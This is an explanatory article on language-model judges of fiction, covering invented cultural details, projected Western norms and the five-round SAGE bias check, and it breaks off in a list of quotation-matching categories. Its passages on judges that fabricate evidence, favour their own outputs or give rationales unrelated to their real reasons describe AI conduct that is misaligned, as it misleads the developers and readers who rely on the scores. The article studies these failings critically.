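# Bias checks for AI judges of literature: invented details and imposed cultural norms

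## How a language model judges a text, and two ways it misjudges other cultures

Researchers and companies now use language models for much of their text grading. A model used this way is called a judge. The practice took hold in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 compare the answers of chat assistants and found that the best judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. It has since spread to translations, summaries, exam answers and fiction.

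Fiction is hard to grade automatically. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text. This works tolerably for translations but badly for short stories, which have no correct version to compare against. Expert readers can judge stories, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A language model judge offers something like an expert's reading for the price of a software call. But when a story comes from another culture, the model may invent cultural details or judge the story by norms foreign to it.

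### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text and C is the context around it, usually instructions, criteria and a scale. The sign ⊕ joins the two into a single prompt. P is the probability that the language model assigns to each possible continuation of that prompt, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model therefore grades a text the same way it writes anything else, by continuing a prompt, and the continuation contains the grade.

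The scale commonly runs from 1 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and sometimes from 0 to 100. Other judges compare two texts and pick the better one, with or without the option of a tie. *LLM Review* (2026) describes a typical set-up for judging fiction. GPT-4o reads one science fiction story at a time and gives it 0 to 5 points on each of five aspects, including character depth, world-building, and ethical and philosophical themes. It scores each story three times, and the reported score is the average.

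Many judges also return a rationale, the written reasons for the score. *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a procedure for evaluating short stories, requires one for every score, along with passages from the story as evidence and a rating of the judge's confidence. Rationales are important for detecting cultural errors because they let a reader see what the judge took to be in the story and what it expected to find there, which a score alone does not.

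Developers use judges' scores to rank models on benchmarks and leaderboards and to control the quality of output, in large part because AI judges cost less than human annotators. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers on five qualities for $77.81, and estimated that human annotators would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. Developers also use the scores in training, where a new model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, point out that a cultural bias in the judge then carries over into the next round of training. By this reasoning, a judge that marks down quiet grief would teach new models to write characters who mourn more openly. Wang and Zhou treat reliable scores as a precondition for giving story-writing models feedback on culture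 and philosophy.

Research on judges' faults has concentrated on three biases: judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because they wrote it. Some of these biases have changed in newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, against 37 and 21 for two from 2024. The newer judges also score padded answers lower, whereas the oldest judge scored them higher. Self-preference seems more persistent, since Yang and colleagues found that among 20 models, the more capable ones often showed more of it.

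In tests of this kind, the experimenter changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and checks whether the verdict changes. This does not work for a story's culture. Removing the culture from a mourning scene would destroy the scene, so detecting cultural errors requires a different method.

### A fabricated detail and a projection

A *fabricated detail* is a cultural, historical or textual claim in a judge's rationale that neither the text nor any real source supports. Computer scientists usually call this hallucination, a wider term for false or baseless output. *Projection* means judging a text by another culture's norms of emotion, thought or style.

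This invented example shows both errors. In a short story set in an East Asian fishing village, a woman comes home from her husband's burial, washes his rice bowl, sets it upside down on the shelf and asks her son whether the nets are dry. The scene ends there. The judge, instructed to rate emotional depth from 1 to 5, gives it a 2 with this rationale: "The author evokes the village custom of burning a drowned man's nets on the third night, but the widow's grief never develops. She does not weep or reflect on her loss, and the scene remains emotionally shallow."

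The judge fabricated the burning nets. They do not appear in the story, and in this example no historian or ethnographer has recorded such a custom. The projection occurs when the judge goes from "does not weep" to "shallow". It is right that the widow does not weep, but it assumes that good fiction expresses grief through tears or interior monologue. A reader who grew up with a different expectation may find the overturned bowl hard to bear.

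To check whether the model invented the custom of burning nets, someone has to search the story and, if the custom is not there, look for a source outside it. Searching the story takes minutes and leaves little room for argument. Searching elsewhere can be slower and less certain, because a real custom may be poorly documented, so failing to find it proves little. Still, whether the custom exists does not depend on anyone's taste.

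Now suppose that an editor cuts the sentence about the nets but leaves the score of 2. Every remaining statement about what happens in the scene is true, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The fault is in the standard the judge applied. Lee and colleagues give an everyday example of the same problem. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see the stores as a source of fresh and reliable meals. A judge that rates a picture of such a meal has to rely on one expectation or the other, and readers can't tell from the score which one it used.

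This can easily happen when judging literary style. In *Culture is Everywhere*, a position paper on how researchers evaluate language models, Oh, Cha and colleagues argue that standards such as "well-structured" writing are wrongly treated as universal. Western readers often prefer concise, linear prose to the dialectical styles that some East Asian readers favour. A Korean email to a superior typically opens with remarks on the weather and good wishes, which an American grader might see as padding. Oh and colleagues warn that applying such standards without examining them risks penalising writing that follows local norms well. They also cite studies in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores, so a 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

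An ethnographer can establish as fact that people in a given village prize composure at a funeral, and a judge could look that up. Knowing this can alert the judge that its own expectation is not the only one available, but it doesn't determine what score a scene deserves. A restrained scene can also be thin, and readers from the village may disagree about whether a particular scene is. Correcting a projection therefore can't simply mean raising the score. The judge has to reread the scene by another standard, and someone has to decide which standard to use.

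The two errors can also occur together. If the judge had complained that the widow *fails* to burn the nets, it would have been judging the story by a custom it had invented. For most purposes it still helps to separate the errors, as Wang and Zhou do. They have their judge check for invented details when it scores a story's treatment of culture, because they argue that cultural and historical claims carry a risk of factual error that judgements of feeling or philosophy do not. When it scores emotion and philosophy, they have it check for Western norms. This division is slightly too strict, since the burning nets appeared in a rationale about emotion.

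### The bias-check round

A *bias-check round* is a step in which a judge rereads its first assessment, looks for named errors and may revise its scores. In the example, the judge would be shown its paragraph about the widow and asked whether it had made up any cultural detail or treated restraint as shallowness. It would then be expected to remove the nets from its assessment and either change its score of 2 or confirm it with better reasons.

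In a bias-check round, the judge can reread its finished rationale and go through the claims one by one, whereas a warning in the original prompt comes before it has made any errors. The check depends on the judge having written a rationale, because a number alone contains no claims to review.

The fullest published version of the idea is SAGE, which Wang and Zhou described in two papers, in May and September 2026. The check is the second of SAGE's five rounds. In the September paper, they list cultural projection, Western-centric norms and hallucinated textual evidence among the risks of any automated evaluation, and acknowledge that their safeguards cannot remove all of the bias.

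### How seldom researchers test judges outside English

A judge's developers could learn how often it makes such errors by comparing its judgments with those of people who know the language and culture. Few have tried this for most languages. The fullest count comes from *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 650 papers that mention both language models and judging. Only 49 of these also mention multilingual settings or low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train a model on. After reading those 49, the surveyors kept 33 in which a model actually evaluates text.

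The contrast between 650 and 33 slightly overstates the neglect. The surveyors removed false hits from the 49 but not from the 650, and a paper may test several languages without mentioning it in the abstract. The archive copy dates from November 2025, so newer work is missing. Still, even the unfiltered 49 are less than 8% of the 650.

Of the 33 papers, 19 include at least one low-resource language, but such languages make up half or more of the list in only eight. No paper includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages are Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. Models from OpenAI's GPT family serve as judges in 26 of the papers. Fifteen papers rely on a single model family, so they have no judge from another family to expose its blind spots.

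Twenty-three of the 33 papers compare the judge with human ratings or reference labels in at least one of the languages they use it for. One team, for example, built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where its reliability was least in doubt. Eight papers don't report any check. They include the paper closest to literature, by Boughorbel and colleagues (2024), in which a model scored short stories that other models had written in Arabic.

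Those checks are worth having because judges' verdicts are often inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu, whose 2025 study the survey includes, measured this consistency across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.

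The survey makes four recommendations:

- Researchers should validate a judge in every language in which they use it, since a good result in English says little about Arabic or Nepali.
- They should keep people involved, with human ratings for at least a small sample in each language, and should document who those people are and which population they represent.
- They should find out whether a measure that does not rely on a language model would do as well, and use such measures alongside the judge.
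- They should look at more than language, because a model may be fluent in a language and still know little of the culture.

A checklist for authors and reviewers restates these recommendations as questions. The third helps least with fiction, because the older measures suit stories poorly. The second bears directly on projection, because specifying whose readings a judge is supposed to match also specifies the standard it judges by. None of the four involves having a judge reread its own work, so a bias-check round would supplement these measures and could not replace them.

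The fourth recommendation applies to SAGE itself. Wang and Zhou tested it on a hundred short stories, including work by Chekhov, Kafka and Lu Xun. All the stories were in English, so if a judge misreads Lu Xun in this test, poor Chinese cannot be the reason.

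## The five rounds of the SAGE procedure

SAGE takes one short story and returns scores on twelve criteria, each with written reasons. Wang and Zhou divide literary quality into six layers of criteria. L1 to L3 cover features of a text that a program can measure by fixed rules. L4 covers culture, L5 emotion and psychology, and L6 existential and philosophical themes. These last three require interpretation, so a language model scores them. Wang and Zhou have tested only L4 to L6, and the bias check applies only to those layers.

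The judge assesses one layer at a time, in five rounds. It scores the story, looks for bias in its own assessment, checks that it has kept to the layer's subject, reviews its evidence and settles the final scores. A second model call, the validator, also scores the story and reviews the first judge's reasoning.

### The twelve criteria

| Layer | Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
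| L4 (cultural) | Intersectional power dynamics | The story shows how class, gender, race, kinship or religion give some people power over others, beyond a simple split into strong and weak |
| L4 | Cultural voice and perspective | The narration treats a culture's customs as familiar, as its members would |
| L4 | Cultural specificity | The story has precise details of time, place, ritual and everyday objects |
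| L4 | Cultural pattern complexity | Several cultural logics meet in the story, or it looks critically at its own |
| L5 (emotional) | Affective complexity | Feelings mix, contradict one another and change |
| L5 | Psychological interiority | Readers learn what the characters think and want |
| L5 | Emotional granularity | The story separates close neighbours such as grief and melancholy, by naming them or through behaviour |
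| L5 | Emotional-narrative coherence | Feelings follow from character and events, without melodrama |
| L6 (existential) | Life philosophy | The story sustains a coherent position on how to live |
| L6 | Moral reflection | Duties conflict, and the story offers no easy answer |
| L6 | Human condition | Death, suffering and other limits shape the characters' lives and do more than move the plot |
| L6 | Meaning exploration | The story deals with how people build, doubt or lose a sense of meaning |

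Wang and Zhou took the criteria from literary and social theory. L4 draws on Pierre Bourdieu's sociology of class and taste, Edward Said's critique of Western writing about the East, and Clifford Geertz's idea that a good description of a culture includes what its customs mean to the people who practise them. L5 draws on affect theory, which studies feeling in literature and society, and Lisa Feldman Barrett's research on how finely people distinguish emotions. L6 draws on existentialism and moral philosophy, along with Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought.

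Wang and Zhou rate well-known works as high, medium or low on each criterion to show that the criteria measure different things. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* is high on power and low on cultural specificity, because the allegory needs little local detail. F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* gets the opposite ratings. Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* and Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* both rate high on power, but they are at opposite ends on voice because Conrad shows Africa through a European observer, while Achebe presents the colonial encounter from within Igbo life.

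A work can also rate high on one emotional or existential criterion and low on another. The narrator of Raymond Carver's "Cathedral" speaks in flat phrases such as "I guess", so the story rates low on granularity, but it rates high on coherence because earlier scenes prepare for his change of heart. In *The Stranger*, Albert Camus gives Meursault a consistent view of life but refuses to judge him morally, so the novel rates high on life philosophy and low on moral reflection. These ratings are reversed for George Eliot's *Middlemarch*.

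Wang and Zhou assigned all these ratings themselves. The ratings clarify what each criterion is for, but they do not show that a language model can distinguish all twelve when it scores an unfamiliar story.

### Scores, confidence and the two modes

The judge scores each criterion from 1.0 to 5.0. Wang and Zhou describe a story at 4.5 or above as exceptional, one from 4.0 to 4.5 as strong, 3.0 to 3.5 as moderate, 2.0 to 2.5 as weak, and 1.0 to 1.5 as having almost nothing to offer on that criterion. The bands leave gaps, so a score of 3.7 has no description. They also depend partly on how much evidence the judge can find. A top score requires "extensive textual evidence", which a long story can supply more easily than a short one.

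The scale has no way to mark a criterion as inapplicable. Wang and Zhou note that the cloned characters in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* have no future and so cannot form a life philosophy in the usual sense. They still rate the novel low on that criterion and explain the rating in a footnote. A judge would also have to give a number and explain it in its rationale.

The judge gives each score a separate confidence rating from 1 to 5. It can therefore give a story 4.0 for moral reflection but a low confidence rating if the evidence is thin.

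The judge scores every story on each layer twice, with different information:

- In text-only mode it receives the story without title, author or publication details. It must cite passages and may not use what it knows about literary works or authors.
- In title-only mode it receives the title and author without the story. It must reconstruct what critics and scholars have written about the work, name them where relevant, and separate settled opinion from speculation.

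For L4, the text-only prompt also excludes prior knowledge of cultural contexts. A judge that recognises a funeral rite may use only what the story explains about it. This should reduce fabricated details, because the judge has less opportunity to add customs from memory. However, it may miss the meaning of a gesture that local readers understand without explanation.

The judge is more likely to invent details in title-only mode, because it has to recall critics' views from its training. If it attributes an opinion to a critic who never held it, it can't catch the error by rereading its answer, because it has neither the story nor the criticism to check against.

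### The standing rules

A system prompt comes before the first round and applies throughout. It gives the judge the role of an expert in the layer's subject, defines the four criteria and lists four rules.

The first rule requires the judge to cite evidence for every score. In text-only mode, this lets a later reader compare the judge's claims with the story. The second rule confines the judge to its own layer, so a judge of emotion must not give a story a higher score for its critique of colonial power. This keeps one strength from raising a story's scores on several layers.

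Under the third rule, the judge must not impose its own assumptions about how characters should express themselves. The L5 prompt includes an explicit warning that restrained expression is not the same as shallow expression. The judge reads this warning before it gives its first score, so any such bias it finds in Round 2 occurred despite the warning.

Finally, the judge must score each criterion separately. Human graders who admire one quality of a work tend to give its other qualities higher scores too, which psychologists call the halo effect. This rule guards against the same bias in the AI judge.

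### One story through the five rounds

Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" (1927) is a useful test of the emotional layer because its characters never name their main subject. An American man and a young woman wait at a Spanish station for the train to Madrid. He wants her to have an "operation", which the reader gradually understands to be an abortion. Wang and Zhou rate the story high on affective complexity and coherence and low on interiority and granularity. The scores below are illustrative and assume text-only mode.

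**Round 1: first scores.** The judge first collects words for feelings, psychological states, techniques that reveal a character's thoughts, and moments of strong feeling. This story has few examples, which might include the woman's plea for the man to stop talking and her closing remark that she feels fine. The judge then scores the four criteria, with confidence ratings, reasons and an estimate of the strength of the evidence. It gives affective complexity a 3.0 because the couple "barely express their feelings".

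**Round 2** is the bias check. The judge looks for invented cultural and historical details on L4, Western norms of emotional expression on L5, and Western philosophical frameworks on L6.

Here the judge corrects for having treated silence as a lack of feeling. It raises affective complexity to 4.0 because the dialogue contains affection, pressure and resentment at once. It also raises granularity from 2.0 to 2.5 because the definition of that criterion allows a story to specify feelings through behaviour. Interiority stays at 1.5 because it measures access to the characters' thoughts, and Hemingway gives almost none.

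This low score for interiority comes from Wang and Zhou's definition, not from a misreading. The definition names interior monologue and similar techniques as signs of a high score, so a story that withholds its characters' thoughts will score badly however fairly the judge applies the definition. Round 2 has the judge correct its use of the criteria but doesn't change the criteria. If they favour one tradition's way of showing character, the corrected score will too.

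**Round 3: the layer boundary.** The judge checks whether its score counts anything that belongs to another layer. It finds that it raised the affective complexity score partly because of the man's social power over the woman, which belongs to L4. It removes that reason and lowers the score to 3.8. Wang and Zhou explicitly prohibit score changes only in Round 4, so this correction appears to be allowed.

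The boundary is harder to apply than to state in the prompt. The woman's resentment makes little sense apart from the man's power over her, so a judge of emotion has to understand the power relation without scoring it.

In **round 4, the evidence review**, the judge rechecks the passages or critics it cited and notes where its inferences go beyond them. It may change its confidence but not its scores. In this case it decides that the granularity score is based on a few ambiguous gestures, so it lowers its confidence from 3 to 2 and leaves the score at 2.5.

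The restriction stops a judge from marking down a quiet story merely because it has few quotable lines. But a badly supported score also stays unchanged in this round, and only its confidence rating drops, so anyone who looks only at the scores will miss the problem. If the judge first notices in this round that a cited passage is not in the story, it can't correct the score until Round 5.

In **round 5**, the judge summarises its main evidence, settles the final scores and rates its confidence in the whole evaluation. It moves affective complexity back to 4.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

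| Criterion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective complexity | 3.0 (4) | 4.0 (4) | 3.8 (4) | 3.8 (4) | 4.0 (4) |
| Psychological interiority | 1.5 (5) | 1.5 (5) | 1.5 (5) | 1.5 (5) | 1.5 (5) |
| Emotional granularity | 2.0 (3) | 2.5 (3) | 2.5 (3) | 2.5 (2) | 2.5 (2) |
| Emotional-narrative coherence | 4.0 (4) | 4.0 (4) | 4.0 (4) | 4.0 (4) | 4.0 (4) |

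*Illustrative scores, with confidence ratings in brackets.*

Wang and Zhou say that a score has converged if it changes by less than 0.3 between Round 4 and Round 5. All four scores in the example meet this condition. The affective complexity score converges even though it ends one point above its first value, because the measure does not count changes made in Round 2.

### The validator and what it sees

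After the fifth round, the validator gives its own scores for the same criteria. It also reviews the first judge's reasoning for projection, unsupported claims, breaches of the layer boundary and misplaced confidence. It lists each problem with a severity rating and assesses how reliable the evaluation is. SAGE flags a criterion for review if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

In Round 2, the judge looks for fabricated details only on the cultural layer. The validator partly fills this gap by looking for them on every layer. If a judge of emotion had invented the custom of burning a drowned man's nets, the validator could catch it even if the L5 bias check missed it.

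Wang and Zhou give conflicting accounts of what the validator receives. In the main text of the May paper, they write that it has no access to the first judge's output, yet in the same passage they have it examine the first judge's reasoning, which would require access. According to the appendix, it receives the complete five-round conversation. The September paper repeats that the validator has no access, but still includes detecting bias and hallucination in its task.

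The appendix is probably more reliable, because it reproduces a condensed version of the validator's prompt, and the tasks in that prompt require the first judge's answers. These accounts would be compatible if the validator scored the story alone before reading the judge's reasoning, but the May paper describes a single pass, in which the model has all its material from the start.

The validator's agreement is weaker evidence for a score if it has seen the first judge's scores and arguments than if it hasn't. After reading five rounds of argument for a 4.0, it may give a score near 4.0 because of the argument rather than because the story supports it. The prompt tells the validator to be sceptical and not to agree automatically, but such an instruction cannot make the second score independent.

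Even in the first case, the judge and the validator would have much in common, because they are the same model with different instructions. If that model treats one culture's way of mourning as a universal norm, it is likely to do so in both roles.

### The stories and the judge model

Wang and Zhou had each of 100 stories, some translated into English, scored on three layers in two modes, which makes 600 evaluations. Each evaluation has five rounds and a validation, so the whole test has 3,600 steps.

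| Group | Stories | Evaluations | Period or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical literature | 50 | 300 | Published 1835–1990 |
| Pulp fiction | 30 | 180 | Published 1880–1950 |
| Stories by language models | 20 | 120 | A public dataset |

Besides Chekhov, Kafka and Lu Xun, the canonical authors include Joyce, Borges, Woolf and García Márquez. The pulp stories, by writers including H. P. Lovecraft and Edgar Rice Burroughs, appeared in commercial magazines such as *Weird Tales* and *Black Mask*. Wang and Zhou list Russian, European, North American, Latin American and Japanese traditions for the canonical group, and Lu Xun adds at least one Chinese story. The list omits African, South Asian and Arabic writing, so its range is narrow for a procedure meant to catch errors about other cultures.

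The twenty generated stories come from a collection of 8,520 that a developer known as lars76 describes in *Story Evaluation Dataset*. Fifteen language models wrote them in response to simple prompts that specified a theme and a word count. The models are small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Wang and Zhou chose ten stories with high ratings, five with average ratings and five with low ratings.

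The May paper's account of these stories conflicts with the dataset's documentation in two places. The paper attributes the quality ratings to human evaluators, but lars76 used four language models. Those models answered fifteen questions about matters such as grammar, dialogue, clichés and plot, none specifically about culture or philosophy. The three quality groups therefore reflect the opinions of other AI judges and provide no human standard to compare SAGE with.

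The other discrepancy is in the length of the stories. Wang and Zhou say that all 100 stories run from 2,000 to 8,000 words, which would keep length from distorting the comparison. But the complete stories in the dataset have about 1,000 to 2,000 words. Unless the twenty chosen stories were unusually long, most of them fall below the stated minimum and had less room for the extensive evidence that a top score requires.

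Title-only mode also suits these stories badly. The judge has to report what scholars think of a work, but no scholarship exists on a story that a model wrote for a dataset. The dataset also has no columns for a title or a human author. Sixty of the 600 evaluations are of this kind. The judge could have said that it lacked information, but it still had to produce scores, presumably from the title and whatever was given in place of an author.

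GPT-5-mini performed all 600 evaluations at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-5 mini*, describes the model as a faster, cheaper version of GPT-5 that is well suited to clearly defined tasks and precise prompts. Input costs $0.25 per million tokens (word fragments), so reading an 8,000-word story six times would cost less than two cents. For the September paper, Wang and Zhou also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 30 of the stories.

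Newer models have replaced GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI will shut it down for general use on 11 December 2026. The company recommends switching to GPT-6.1 Terra. Most researchers who rerun Wang and Zhou's prompts after that date will therefore be testing a different judge.

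## Invented cultural and historical details, and the check for them

An AI judge writes its reasons by continuing a prompt, so it doesn't look up a custom before mentioning it. It can mention funeral rites in its rationale because critics often do so when discussing stories set in fishing villages, even if the story it is judging has none.

SAGE requires evidence for every score, which adds to the pressure on the judge to invent details. A high score for cultural specificity needs several precise details, and a short scene may have only one or two. The judge can add plausible customs, dates, allusions and critics from its training data.

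The reasons a judge gives may also have little to do with how it reached its score. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two summaries of the same document. They varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to an older kind of program. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the labels had no bearing on quality. Judges that had first seen false labels changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the true ones, so what they had written about accuracy or fluency can't have been the whole reason for the first verdict. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger judges may change their verdicts less often. But the result suggests that deleting a false reason from a rationale may not remove the real cause of the score.

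### Four kinds of invention

Suppose that a judge in text-only mode scores the story of the fishing-village widow for cultural specificity. The story names no country, and its key sentence reads: "She washed his rice bowl and set it upside down on the shelf." The judge gives it 4.0, for five reasons:

1. The story shows mourning through a household object: "She washed his rice bowl … upside down on the shelf."
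2. The narrator calls the widow "a wife of the tide".
3. The villagers burn a drowned man's nets on the third night.
4. The bowl recalls the Japanese custom of offering the dead rice with chopsticks standing in it.
5. By turning the bowl over, the widow rejects her husband's authority.

The first claim is correct because the rice bowl is in the story. "A wife of the tide" is a false quotation, and the claim about burning nets is false about the culture. The claim about chopsticks is true of Japanese mourners, who do make such offerings, but the story has no chopsticks, no offering and no stated link to Japan. The claim about authority over-reads an ambiguous gesture. The widow may be rejecting her husband, grieving for him or simply letting the bowl drain.

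A fact-checker would easily miss the problem with the chopsticks, because any reference work on Japanese funerals confirms the custom. The judge invented only the custom's connection with the story. It credited the author with a detail it had supplied itself, and so gave the story a higher score for specificity.

Over-reading is harder to call an error, because interpreting ambiguous passages is part of a critic's job. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, used several language models to search Cormac McCarthy's twelve novels for allusions to the King James Bible. In *Child of God*, the ground swallows a team of mules, and the models connected this with the Book of Numbers, where the earth swallows Korah's rebels. Cameron admits that this could be a stock image but finds the thematic link reasonable. A phrase in *Blood Meridian*, "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them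 desirable young men", is a clearer allusion, since it repeats Ezekiel 23:12 word for word.

Cameron found no earlier critic who had recorded the Ezekiel allusion. The same is true of 234 of the 349 allusions in the catalogue, which labels each one as attested or unattested. A judge's claim can therefore be new without being invented, and readers can check this one against the Bible. The same labels in a judge's rationale would help readers separate what critics have said from what the judge has noticed.

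### The questions in SAGE's cultural check

Wang and Zhou's Round 2 instructions for L4 begin with three questions about hallucination, followed by one each on confidence, citation and layer boundaries. The last question anticipates Round 3.

**Did the judge make claims that the text does not support?** This question is the broadest and probably the most useful. A judge that compares its five claims with the story should find that the narrator's phrase about the tide, the burning nets and the chopsticks do not appear in it. However, the question does not define "support". The story never says that the widow is grieving, but few readers would call that claim unsupported.

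**Did it fabricate cultural or historical details?** The judge can consult only the story and its own memory. If its training made the burning of nets seem plausible in Round 1, that detail may seem plausible again in Round 2. The judge may also accept the chopsticks detail because the custom is real. In text-only mode, where the judge may not use outside knowledge of the culture, a stricter rule would be easier to apply: remove any custom that the story doesn't mention, real or invented.

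**Did it over-interpret ambiguous evidence?** This question should make the judge reconsider the claim about the husband's authority. But the judge can only recognise the gesture as ambiguous if it thinks of another meaning, which may depend on knowing how people in such a village treat the belongings of the dead. The question could also lead the judge to withdraw a good but unusual reading.

This kind of over-reading may also come from projection. A judge that expects widows to resent their husbands will read resentment into the bowl. Since L4 has no projection question in Round 2, the judge must either catch this as over-interpretation or leave it to the validator.

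**Were the confidence ratings accurate for the strength of the evidence?** This question can catch a rating of 5 based on one overturned bowl, but not an invention that seems well supported to the judge. Even a correct answer may only lower the rating and leave the false claim in place.

**Did the judge cite specific textual evidence for every claim?** The claims about the nets and the chopsticks fail this check because neither includes a quotation. The claim about the tide passes because it includes one, even though the quotation is false. The question could even lead to new inventions if a judge makes up a quotation to supply a missing citation.

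Wang and Zhou do not report how many inventions these questions caught. A count would include only the inventions the judge noticed, so it would not show how well models find their own errors.

### Why title-only mode invites invention

How much a judge has to invent in title-only mode depends on the story. In training, it may have read a great deal of criticism about a famous Chekhov story but very little about a minor story from *Weird Tales*. Even for the stories by language models, which no critics have written about, the judge's average title-only scores stayed within 0.1 points of those it gave after reading them.

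The L4 questions make little sense in title-only mode, because "supported by the text" has no meaning when the judge doesn't have the text. The judge would have to quote the story from memory to cite "specific textual evidence". Wang and Zhou's published example of the L4 check has no separate wording for this mode.

Legal examinations are roughly comparable because candidates also have to cite authorities. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) counted false references to laws and precedents in answers by OpenAI's o3. When the model had neither sample answers nor the text of the law, 34.7% of its 681 references were false. Sample answers reduced the rate to 30.8%, and adding the text of the law reduced it to 22.8%. False references made up 66.9% of those to precedents, compared with 14.8% of those to laws.

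A critic's opinion of a story is more like a precedent than a law, because it is one of many and is often preserved in other people's summaries. The higher figure is therefore more worrying for title-only mode. But o3 was answering exam questions, not judging literature, and it is no longer a current model, so the percentages don't carry over to current AI judges.

Software can check whether a cited work exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a program that looks up each citation in the scholarly databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar and labels it as existing, fabricated or unresolved. In a check of these labels, "existing" was correct 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88%. "Unresolved" was correct only 43% of the time, and most of the citations it mislabeled were fabricated.

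*CiteCheck* (2026) adds a language model that compares the citation with the closest real publication and scores the match from 0 to 10. A publication date that is off by one or two years counts as a minor error, so the model doesn't treat a misremembered date as an invented source. Neither method shows that a critic holds the opinion attributed to them. A judge could cite Edward Said's *Orientalism* with the right publisher and year but attribute to it a reading of Chekhov that the book doesn't contain.

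### A judge compared with professional literary translators

A judge can also make false cultural claims when it has the text. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with professional translators who marked errors in literary translations. They used six poems and extracts from short stories and thrillers, each about 100 to 180 words long. The results cover translations from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. Each text had one version by a human translator, one by GPT-4o, and one by a translator who corrected GPT-4o's version, for a total of 27 translations.

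The judge marked 325 errors and the professionals 284. They marked the same passage only 92 times, so the professionals saw no error in 72% of the passages that the judge objected to, and the judge missed about two thirds of the errors that they found. Some of the errors it missed were major ones. Adding up the counts for the individual texts shows how much the results depended on who had translated them:

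| Translation | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by the judge | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 49 | 104 | 14 |
| Machine, corrected by a translator | 80 | 110 | 29 |
| Machine | 157 | 109 | 48 |

*These sums differ by one or two from the totals that Gerrits and colleagues report.*

The professionals found three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones, while the judge found about the same number in both. The judge also marked the most errors in the poems and the fewest in the thrillers, and the professionals did the reverse.

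Several of the judge's objections concerned culture. An American "second floor" is one flight of stairs up, which Dutch speakers call the first floor. The judge marked the human translator's "eerste verdieping" (first floor) as an error, but did not object to the same words in the corrected machine translation. It also objected to two Catalan translations that converted feet and inches into metres, but not to the machine translation that kept the original units. In another passage, it objected to a Dutch translation of "fifteen feet" as five metres. That objection is partly right, since fifteen feet is about 4.6 metres.

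The professionals also marked 38 solutions as especially good. The judge marked 15 of these as errors, seven of them major.

The professionals who marked the errors had also produced the translations, so they may have recognised and favoured their own work. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 come from the same company, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style. The study also used only a few short texts. Bias among the professionals could explain part of the gap between human and machine translation, but not why the judge accepted "eerste verdieping" in one version and rejected it in another.

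SAGE's questions would probably not have caught the objection to the first floor, because the judge can quote the disputed words exactly from the text. The judge is wrong about how Dutch speakers number floors, and correcting that requires knowledge from outside the text.

### Human and model readings of historical sources

Judges have done better on accounts of history. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), models judged whether answers written by other models distorted the past. Five people rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched the human majority in 86.2% of cases. On a measure that corrects for chance, this agreement was 0.724, compared with 0.560 among the individual raters. The comparison somewhat overstates the judges' reliability, because a majority verdict evens out individual errors, but the result still gives some reason to trust models on questions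 of this kind.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares labels that people and models gave to historical sources, then examines two disagreements closely. The historian settled what the passages meant using context that the models lacked, because much of the relevant material is undigitised or behind paywalls. The paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal, and it does not claim that people are better annotators. Two selected passages can't show how often such errors occur, but they do show why an AI judge may be unable to correct a claim about a village's customs from memory if the only record is in a local archive.

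### Matching quotations to the story

A program can check a quotation by searching the story for the quoted words, which takes no knowledge of literature or culture. It would find that "a wife of the tide" does not appear in the story. But a simple search would also reject the accurate quotation about the rice bowl, because the judge shortened it with an ellipsis.

The same problem arose in *GRACE* (2026), a project that built a dataset of questions about Canadian law. A language model often joined separate parts of a legal provision into one quotation, and a simple search would have treated these as fabricated. The project therefore sorts quotations into six groups:

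- exact matches
- matches after the program ignores spacing and text formatting
- matches after it also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation
- quotations assembled from separate passages, all of which are in the source
- quotations with at least half of their parts in the source
- unsupported quotations

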